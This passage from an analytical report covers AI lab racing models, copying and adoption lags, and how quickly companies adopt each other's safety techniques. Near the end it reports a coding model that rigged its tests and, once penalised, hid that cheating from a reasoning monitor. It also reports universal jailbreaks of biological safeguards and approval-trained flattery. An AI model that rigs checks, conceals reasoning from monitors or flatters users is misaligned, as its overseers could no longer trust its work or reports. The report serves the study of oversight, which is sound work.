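| 5 | 2.4 months | 96% | 0.10 a year | 0.19 a year |

Without free copying, firms try very hard when they are level, but they rarely are. When copying is moderately fast, they try less hard but are level more often, and the frontier moves faster. When copying takes only weeks, they are almost always level and hardly try at all. Progress at the frontier therefore rises and then falls as copying gets faster, which is another inverted U.

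The choice of a year is arbitrary, so we can't tell from the table which side of the peak AI companies are on. The model also has the leader stop and wait for a rival to catch up, which is an important difference from the real AI industry.

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues studied 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin the firms' profit margins were. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5 per cent. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also looked at competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority, and still found an inverted U. Industries whose firms were close in productivity also produced more patents at every level of competition, which supports the idea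 that close rivals push each other.

Later results are mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen report that more competition was associated with less innovation in one study of American data, but with more innovation in a study of Spanish data. In antitrust cases, innovation rose after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but a study of price-fixing cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating. Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that competition helps innovation more often than it harms it. Griffith is not a neutral judge, because she co-wrote the 2005 paper.

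This evidence is only a rough guide to AI. The British study measured competition, not the speed of copying, and we can learn little from the profit margins of companies that spend far more than they earn in the hope of a much larger prize.

### What if every lab published everything?

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, labs fear a catastrophe as well as lost profit. Three racing labs accept another month of delay only if the hazard it avoids is at least 8.25 per cent, whereas under a common rule the threshold would be 0.25 per cent. Gan's third proposition is that labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if each one published all its capability findings immediately.

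Consider a lab whose extra research would bring its arrival forward by a month:

1. Its rivals read the findings at once, so they also arrive a month earlier. The lab's chance of winning the prize stays at one third. It gains nothing from the contest, which had supplied 7.5 points of the hurdle.
2. All three labs' systems now advance sooner. The lab's research therefore adds the whole of V to the hazard it faces, where previously it added only a third. This removes another 0.5 points.
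3. The lab still gains 0.25 per cent from receiving its payoff a month earlier. It speeds up only if V is below that figure, just as the common rule would require.

The takeoff period then lasts 69 months instead of 18. If labs kept their findings private but speed had no effect on who won the prize, the period would last 55 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 per cent instead of 6. Most of the delay therefore comes from removing the incentive to get ahead.

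A publication lag makes getting ahead worthwhile again, because a lab can use its discovery alone until the others read about it. Gan doesn't calculate how much competition this restores, but his formula for the prize allows a rough estimate. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With three labs, a 3-month head start raises the leader's chance of winning from 33 to 39 per cent, and a 12-month head start to 55 per cent.

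Ordinary copying has the same effect as delayed publication, except that the leader doesn't choose it. If rivals always catch up within three months, no lab can gain more than about six percentage points by hurrying. But the first month of a lead is worth as much as before, so a short lag limits the reward for speed without removing it.

Gan notes that real publication also differs from his ideal because labs may keep some research private and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. If Chinese labs read everything and published nothing, they could get ahead, and American labs would have a reason to hurry again. In the model, labs with the same findings also arrive on the same date, but a real lab with ten times as many chips could use a new method much sooner.

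The labs in Gan's model spend no money on research, which affects them only through timing and risk. If research also cost them money, each lab would have a reason to wait for the others' findings, and they might go even more slowly. Economists usually worry about this effect of spillovers, but the delay could be an advantage for a technology as dangerous as the one in Gan's baseline.

### Knowing what a rival is doing

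Copying a capability and learning that it exists can take very different amounts of time. The information lag is the time before a rival learns what a developer has done. Rivals knew about OpenAI's o1 on the day of its release but took months to match it, while DeepMind finished its Gopher model a year before publishing it. Shortening the copying lag makes a lead less valuable, while shortening the information lag lets rivals respond sooner when a company speeds up.

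Fudenberg and Koh add an information lag to their model of pacing, in which two firms can choose to advance only as fast as safety improves. A new AI model stays secret for a fixed period before the firm deploys it, and it earns money and creates risk only once deployed. Each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as everything it can see suggests that the other is doing the same. If it sees a violation, it races from then on.

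A firm that cheats can get ahead during the whole lag before its rival notices. Suppose firms that put safety first advance at half the maximum speed, and the lag is six months. The cheating firm then builds a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Once the rival notices, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are now moving at maximum speed. This lasting lead makes the threat of a race a weaker deterrent to cheating.

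The effect of the copying lag depends on the hazard. In the earlier example with a constant hazard, where α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half speed, firms won't pace at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and can pace at any lag if it is above 1. Between those values, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. If the unit of time is a year and firms discount the future at the very high rate of 3 that the paper uses in its examples, the longest lag at which they can pace is about one month at a hazard of 0.6, four months at 0.8 and seven months at 0.9.

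A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that expect each other to race will still race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, work inside them and report on unreleased models. Such reports would help only if rivals believed them and the evaluator could see everything important.

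### When firms wait for each other to stop

Delayed news can also prevent a race from ending. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that advance at full speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped. They can still sell what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where a firm would no longer gain by continuing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

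When a firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped, it keeps racing in the meantime, which lets it pull ahead and keeps both firms in danger. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm ever gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop, so a long delay makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

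In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If time is measured in years, endless racing is then self-enforcing only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. For firms ten times as impatient, the threshold is 18 months. A delay that long is more plausible for a secret military programme than for a company whose rivals watch every release.

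Faster news creates a different temptation, which is to stop second. A firm that waits for its rival to stop gains some ground in the meantime and can be sure that the rival has really stopped. If both firms know that the other is rational, this does little harm, and the extra delay from waiting shrinks as detection improves. The temptation is more serious when each firm suspects that the other will never stop.

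Suspicious firms could agree to stop on the same date. Fast news undermines this plan, because each firm loses little by continuing past the date to check that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope the other follows. Fast news helps this plan, because a willing rival follows sooner.

In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. An agreed date can then work if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, and stopping first becomes worthwhile if it takes less than about seven months. At delays in between, both firms race until disaster, so cutting the average delay from three years to one would make the outcome worse.

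With these numbers, this trap exists only if each firm puts the chance that its rival would stop at between about 7 and 12 per cent. If the chance is higher, stopping first becomes worthwhile before news travels fast enough to undermine the agreed date. The results also depend on stops being permanent, but OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on how far a race goes no longer applies if firms can restart.

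### Have close followers reduced the leaders' investment?

If fast copying discouraged AI companies, the effect should have been visible after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap, open-weight rival to OpenAI's o1, in January 2025. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

The largest buyers of chips did not cut back. Eight days later, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion on capital investment that year, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. The four biggest American spenders then planned to raise their combined total by more than 75% in 2026. Meanwhile, open-weight models stayed roughly four to eight months behind the leading models.

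This is evidence against the view that copying at its present speed stops leaders from investing, but it doesn't show that copying made them invest more. Demand for AI was growing quickly, and the companies might have spent more if nobody had been able to copy them. Much of the investment also keeps its value after a rival catches up, since a data centre that trained one model can train the next or serve customers.

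The behavior of particular companies is better evidence that close rivals put pressure on each other. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 in response to Google's progress, though it denied hurrying its releases. In November 2026, the three leading American companies each released a new flagship model within eight days. A company with a secure two-year lead would have had less reason to declare a code red or to release a flagship when its rivals did.

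A lead of a few months also still seems valuable. OpenAI's business customers increased their use of its strongest models much faster than their overall use of its models, which suggests that many of them won't settle for older, weaker ones. If customers became content with a free model six months old, the leaders would find it much harder to recover the cost of their next model.

### Could a follower use the leader's own model to overtake it?

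A company that automates AI research could extend its lead by using each model to help build the next. But if it also sells access to those models, a fast follower could use them in the same way. Suppose the leader uses model 1 to build model 2, and model 2 to build model 3. A follower that buys access to model 3 could use it to build model 4 without having paid to develop the first three.

How much this helps the follower depends on when it gets access. Suppose building model 4 takes four months with model 3's help. If the leader releases model 3 on the day it is ready, a follower with equal skills and chips can finish model 4 at the same time as the leader. If the leader withholds model 3 for four months, it has model 4 by the time the follower can start.

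The leader can therefore protect itself by using its best models internally and selling weaker or more specialised ones. It can also limit how much each customer runs, since automated research may need an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, partly so that competitors can't train on it, and Anthropic makes organisations apply for access to Mythos.

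These defences have weaknesses. A customer may break its contract without the leader noticing, and someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without limits. A leader that holds back its best model also gives up the income from selling it, which is hard for a company that needs to pay for its next data centre.

Even full access, though, would give the follower a very good researcher but not the leader's code, data or record of failed experiments. The follower would also need chips. If it had a quarter of the leader's computing power, and research speed rose with the square root of computing power, it would take eight months instead of four to build model 4.

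Keeping the best model internal lengthens the copying lag, but it can also lengthen the information lag, because rivals no longer know what the leader has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a longer information lag makes it harder for companies to hold back together. An evaluator inside the company could reduce this problem by telling rivals how capable the hidden model is without letting them use it.

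## Does slow uptake by businesses and armed forces delay the transformation?

Slow uptake probably delays most of AI's economic and military effects by years, whether or not companies race to invent it. It delays AI research much less, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory within days. It also gives little protection against hackers, who don't need anyone's approval to use a new tool.

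### Why electric factories took forty years

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to an article on the History News Network. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power, according to the economist Paul David, cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share in American manufacturing at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. The output that manufacturers got from a given amount of capital and labour had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about thirty years, then grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

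The main obstacle was the existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts on several floors. While the building and its machines still worked, replacing them didn't pay. Many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which left the layout as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

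Electricity also had to become cheap, which happened after about 1914, when large regional power stations began to replace factories' own generators. The end of mass immigration from Europe then helped push real industrial wages 50 to 70 per cent above their level of a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. David and Wright therefore warn against attributing the surge to technology alone.

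A race between motor manufacturers might have produced a better motor a few years sooner, but it couldn't have made the steam plants wear out faster. The factories were in much the same position as the navy with the fixed refit schedule.

AI has an advantage over the electric motor because it runs on computers that offices already own. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reports that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent two years before. Other obstacles remain, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulators to approve them, hospitals to install them and doctors to learn to use them.

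Hospitals have good reasons for caution. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. A doctor who relied on such a tool could face a malpractice claim.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow the same pattern as electricity. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, divides the path from invention to effect into four stages:

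1. Researchers develop a method. They can lose years by crowding around the same popular ideas.
2. Companies turn the method into products, which must be reliable as well as capable. An AI that passes the bar exam may still be of little use to a lawyer, whose job isn't answering exam questions.
3. People learn to use the products, at human speed.
4. Organisations, laws and social norms adapt.

Arvind Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. He and Sayash Kapoor clarified in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they don't expect capabilities to stop improving. Most of the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI system, so a better system can't remove them. Their view should therefore be judged by how people use AI, rather than by breakthroughs or disappointing models.

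They also distinguish deployment (making a capability available) from diffusion (its spread into use). A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

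AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys evidently counted different things. But even the higher figure measures only individual use, and a hospital's staffing, waiting times and costs can stay the same when many of its doctors consult a chatbot.

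### How much businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by that definition rose from 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, which accounts for most of the jump in reported use from 10 to 17 per cent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the Bureau's data, shows that use on the wider definition rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in late September 2026.

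If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, it will reach half by late 2029. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so this could happen sooner.

The next survey is harder to interpret because its wording changed. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions from 19 October. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering yes slipped to 24.2 per cent, while the share that did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. The new name may well have confused some firms, so the small fall in reported use is weak evidence of a real decline.

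Counting firms makes AI use look rarer than it is, because a shop with two employees counts as much as a bank with 20,000. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's average of six surveys to early October puts AI use at 40.7 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Use also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (May 2026) reported about 40 per cent in the information sector and 14 per cent in retail.

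Firms that report using AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. An October revision covered seven countries and found that 78 per cent of firms used AI, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a news report by the Bulgarian outlet 24 Chasa. Executives in that version credited AI with adding only about 0.2 per cent a year to productivity growth.

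Few companies have reorganised their work around AI. In a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries, only 15 per cent reported substantial or complete changes to jobs, according to IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026). Some companies have added AI without changing their procedures, so employees work faster and then wait for the same approvals as before.

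Software companies should face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI, but even there, large gains in coding produce smaller gains for customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The gap between coding and releases could arise if writing code is 36 per cent of the work of releasing a product and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total work would then fall to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent of what it was, so the same team could release 30 per cent more products. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 per cent unless design, testing and review also sped up.

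Rapid progress in AI can give firms a reason to delay adopting it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to make an AI investment that it can't easily reverse. Suppose rebuilding the firm's operations around AI costs $10 million, and the firm looks five years ahead. With today's AI, it would save $3 million a year, for a net gain of $5 million. If next year's AI would save $5 million a year, waiting a year brings a net gain of $10 million, even though the firm loses the first year's savings. If next year's AI would save only $3.5 million a year, the firm does better to start now.

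A race that speeds up AI progress could therefore make some businesses commit later. They would still have reason to run small pilots if the lessons applied to the next model. A system that lets the firm swap in new models removes most of the reason to wait. In the example, the firm would save $3 million in the first year and $5 million in each of the next four, for a net gain of $13 million.

### AI research needs only one user

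The AI Futures Project's stronger argument is that an AI that speeds up AI research doesn't need to spread through the economy, because only its developer has to use it. The developer's staff are experts, no regulator has to approve the tool and there is nothing to buy. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a *TIME* report that Claude writes 70 to 90 per cent of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models. The software study shows that much more code doesn't bring equally faster results, but Anthropic clearly did not have to wait years to adopt its own product.

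Narayanan and Kapoor reply that building powerful AI also depends on the outside world. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because developers could expand their tests only as fast as safety allowed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement largely to whether a company could develop human-level AI without such real-world practice. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so slow learning may be a flaw in today's AI that research can correct.

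The AI Futures Project seems right about AI research itself, because a company can train a small model, test it and learn from the result inside its own data centre. But some of the experience needed to run a hospital or command a brigade exists only in hospitals and brigades. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Slow uptake could still delay the research by cutting off its funding. If businesses keep using AI for only an hour or two a week, investors might lose patience before AI companies reach their goal.

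Once a company has much more capable AI, that AI might also help everyone else adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that such systems could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, which would make history a poor guide to how quickly they spread. Suppose a medical system needs 24 months for approval, 12 for installation and 12 for training. If a better AI installed itself ten times as fast and halved the training time, the total would fall from 48 months to about 31. Approval would still take 24 of those months unless the government shortened it. Advanced AI would probably shorten adoption lags considerably in office work, but much less in medicine, construction and other fields where people must test or build something physical.

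### What decides which countries adopt first

Governments face the same difficulties, and political scientists have studied how these affect the balance of power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Cost matters less when the technology also has a civilian market. Change is easier for organisations that experiment, define their purpose broadly and haven't become rigid with age.

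If an innovation is expensive but easy to fit into existing units, the inventor's advantage lasts only until other rich countries pay for it. If it requires deep reorganisation, even a rich inventor can fall behind. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy continued to see carriers mainly as support for battleships. Japan and the United States learned to use them as the main striking force, and in 1941 Japan sent six against Pearl Harbor.

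By this theory, armed forces should adopt AI tools quickly but be slow to change how they fight. Training a leading model is very expensive, but an armed force can pay for access to one or download an open-weight model. Reorganising to make good use of it is harder. An army that uses AI to find targets faster gains little if officers still take a day to approve a strike. It must also decide who is responsible when the AI is wrong.

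In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across many industries than from inventing the most important new technologies and dominating the industries that make them, which is a common explanation for a country's rise. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. Ding credits this to American schools and professional bodies that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, and he thinks this broad training mattered more to America's rise than scientific brilliance.

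Ding thinks China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, a point the ChinaTalk podcast discusses in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Robot installations are some evidence against this view. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. In August 2025 the Chinese government also set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach over 70 per cent penetration by 2027. The target doesn't show that China will achieve this, but the government evidently agrees with Ding that spreading technology matters.

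### The American and Chinese armed forces

The Pentagon has recently made AI software available quickly. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $800 million in total with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to roughly three million military and civilian staff, and in January 2026 it told its offices to make new models available within 30 days of public release. Access can also end abruptly. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

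Using AI in operations has taken much longer. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which finds possible targets in images and other data. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's staff. But the gains can be very large where a unit reorganises around it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had practised in exercises for years, which fits Horowitz's emphasis on experimentation.

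New equipment takes even longer to adopt. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. By the deadline it had received only hundreds. The delays came more from production, procurement and getting different systems to work together than from the lack of a capable enough AI model.

China's armed forces are more secretive, so most of the evidence is about what they buy and display. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. In September the army showed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing. Researchers at Georgetown studied nearly 3,000 AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers. The financial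 barrier therefore seems low for China too, despite its shortage of advanced chips.

Organisation is probably China's larger problem. Its forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so they have little recent combat experience to test new methods against. China removed many senior commanders through anti-corruption investigations in 2025, and in January 2026 it put Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, under investigation. Officers who fear an investigation may avoid experiments that could fail. But the purge may also remove people who would have resisted change, and it's too early to tell which effect is stronger.

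On this evidence, the United States is ahead in using AI in real operations, while China may find it easier to mass-produce the drones that carry it. Neither country publishes enough to show how many of its units now fight differently because of AI.

### When slow uptake cancels a lead

Slow adoption doesn't necessarily shrink the advantage of being first. Suppose one country develops an AI for commanding drone fleets eight months before its rival.

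| Situation | Leader's uptake lag | Follower's uptake lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find it equally hard to adopt | 60 months | 60 months | Leader is 8 months ahead |
| Follower learns from the leader's mistakes | 60 months | 48 months | Follower is 4 months ahead |
| Follower's army resists reorganisation | 60 months | 90 months | Leader is 38 months ahead |
| Both must wait for ships due in month 72 | 72 months | 64 months | Level |

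If both countries take five years to adopt AI, the leader's advantage arrives five years later but lasts just as long. The leader loses that advantage when the follower can copy an organisation that already works, or when both depend on something neither can speed up. Chinese models have been only about seven months behind American ones on average, while adoption takes years. In most of the economy and most of the armed forces, taking a year less than its rival to adopt AI therefore helps a country more than inventing it seven months sooner.

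Being first matters more where the developer can use the AI without waiting for customers to adopt it. This applies most to AI research, where a leader could extend its lead while its customers are still running pilots.

Hacking is the other important exception. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. A few people with a new model could start at once, while the schools, hospitals and power companies they attack might take years to adopt the same AI for defence. Slow uptake would then increase the danger from a new capability, because it would hold back only the defenders.

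## How quickly do competitors adopt each other's safety techniques?

The leading American companies have usually adopted some version of a rival's safety technique within two to eight months. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have often taken more than a year. These lags are harder to measure than capability lags, because anyone can test what a released model can do, but few outsiders can see how its developer trained it or what safeguards it has.

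### Promises, working use and outside checks

In the earlier example, Company A ran its checker in month 2 and Company B ran it in month 9, so the adoption lag was seven months. The lag would be the same if B had announced in month 3 that it would adopt the checker and an outside tester had first confirmed in month 15 that it worked. Measuring to the announcement would wrongly give a lag of one month, and measuring to the outside confirmation would wrongly give 13.

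Sometimes no outsider checks a company's reported progress on safety. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

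| Technique | First working use | Rivals' promise | Rivals' working use (adoption lag) | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | OpenAI, January 2022 | None | Anthropic, April 2022 (3 months); Baidu, March 2023 (14); Meta, July 2023 (18) | Users can compare the answers |
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | 16 companies, May 2024 | OpenAI, December 2023 (3 months); Google, May 2024 (8); Meta, February 2025 (16); xAI, August 2025 (23) | Anyone can read it, but few can check compliance |
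| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | In earlier frameworks | OpenAI, July 2025 (2 months); Google, August 2025 (2); xAI, August 2025 (3) | Testers can try to defeat them |
| Keeping written reasoning out of training rewards | OpenAI, September 2024 | Researchers at several companies, July 2025 | Unclear | Requires access to training |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI, narrower access agreed in November 2026 (1 month) | Evaluators can report what they couldn't see |

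### Training on human feedback

To train a model on human feedback, a developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as safety research, because people can often recognise good behaviour they can't define in code. In one test, they used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

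In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a group of language models trained this way, the default for its paying developers. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The new models did slightly worse on some standard tests, but OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing in some of the original training data.

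Anthropic described its own model trained on human feedback in April 2022. It could move quickly because several of its founders had worked on the method at OpenAI, and Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper. Others waited until ChatGPT showed how popular such a model could be. Baidu presented its chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and Meta released a comparable open-weight model about four months after that. Their lags of 14 and 18 months therefore mostly reflect the time before they had a commercial reason to act.

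This is the clearest case of safety and commercial interests aligning, but they don't always. People like to hear that they are right, so a model trained for approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies that copied human feedback for its commercial benefits had less commercial reason to correct this weakness.

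### Published safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the protections it will need if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

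OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic. Four days after Google DeepMind's release, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that February. They had been able to read Anthropic's framework for well over a year, so the deadline probably explains their timing better than the difficulty of writing one. xAI published a draft that same month and a full version in August.

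A safety framework is a promise about what a company will do later. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy that required them. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, 19 months after publishing its own framework. Publication dates show how quickly companies accepted the idea, but they are little evidence of whether companies would follow their frameworks when that meant giving something up.

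### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic activated its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI activated comparable protections 56 days later. In August, Google added safeguards to a new reasoning model, and xAI described filters for its Grok 4 model.

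These dates are so close that the companies probably weren't copying one another. They reached similar capabilities at similar times, and each already had a framework specifying what to do next. OpenAI had also been running a monitor for biological and chemical requests on its o3 model since April, five weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so by that measure Anthropic was the follower.

Early classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 per cent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests, according to tests that Anthropic published in early 2025. A version the company described a year later added only about 1 per cent to the computing. Filters can still block scientists whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

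Outsiders can check this technique by trying to defeat it. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the safeguards were improving. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

### Keeping written reasoning honest

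A monitor can check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of cheating. In March 2025, OpenAI described an experiment on a model that was learning to write code and sometimes rigged the tests used to check its work. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

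The lesson for other developers is to read a model's reasoning but leave it out of the training rewards. OpenAI had already said when it released o1 in September 2024 that it couldn't train its policies or users' preferences into the model's reasoning if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. In July 2025, researchers from several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, jointly urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models, but their recommendation didn't commit their employers.

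DeepSeek did the opposite with R1. In its January 2025 paper, it reported judging the whole response for harmlessness, including the reasoning, and rewarding the model for reasoning in a single language. DeepSeek may not have known about the drawback, since OpenAI didn't publish its experiment until two months later. We know about the choice only because DeepSeek published its method.

Prioritizing safety may also become a greater competitive disadvantage. A new design might be more efficient but do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, and a company that refused to use it could fall behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it now assesses how an important algorithmic advance would affect monitoring before using it in training.

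### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators saw very little at first, but have since gained more access. The list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work as informal pilots, and the testers of GPT-4 didn't have the final version. By October 2025, METR could use unpublished documents and staff interviews to review one of Anthropic's risk reports. In early 2026, the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) let METR test their strongest internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

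On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day. Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic would pay for the work, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

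The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed at least part of this description. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and the measures discussed included having staff watch the evaluators work.

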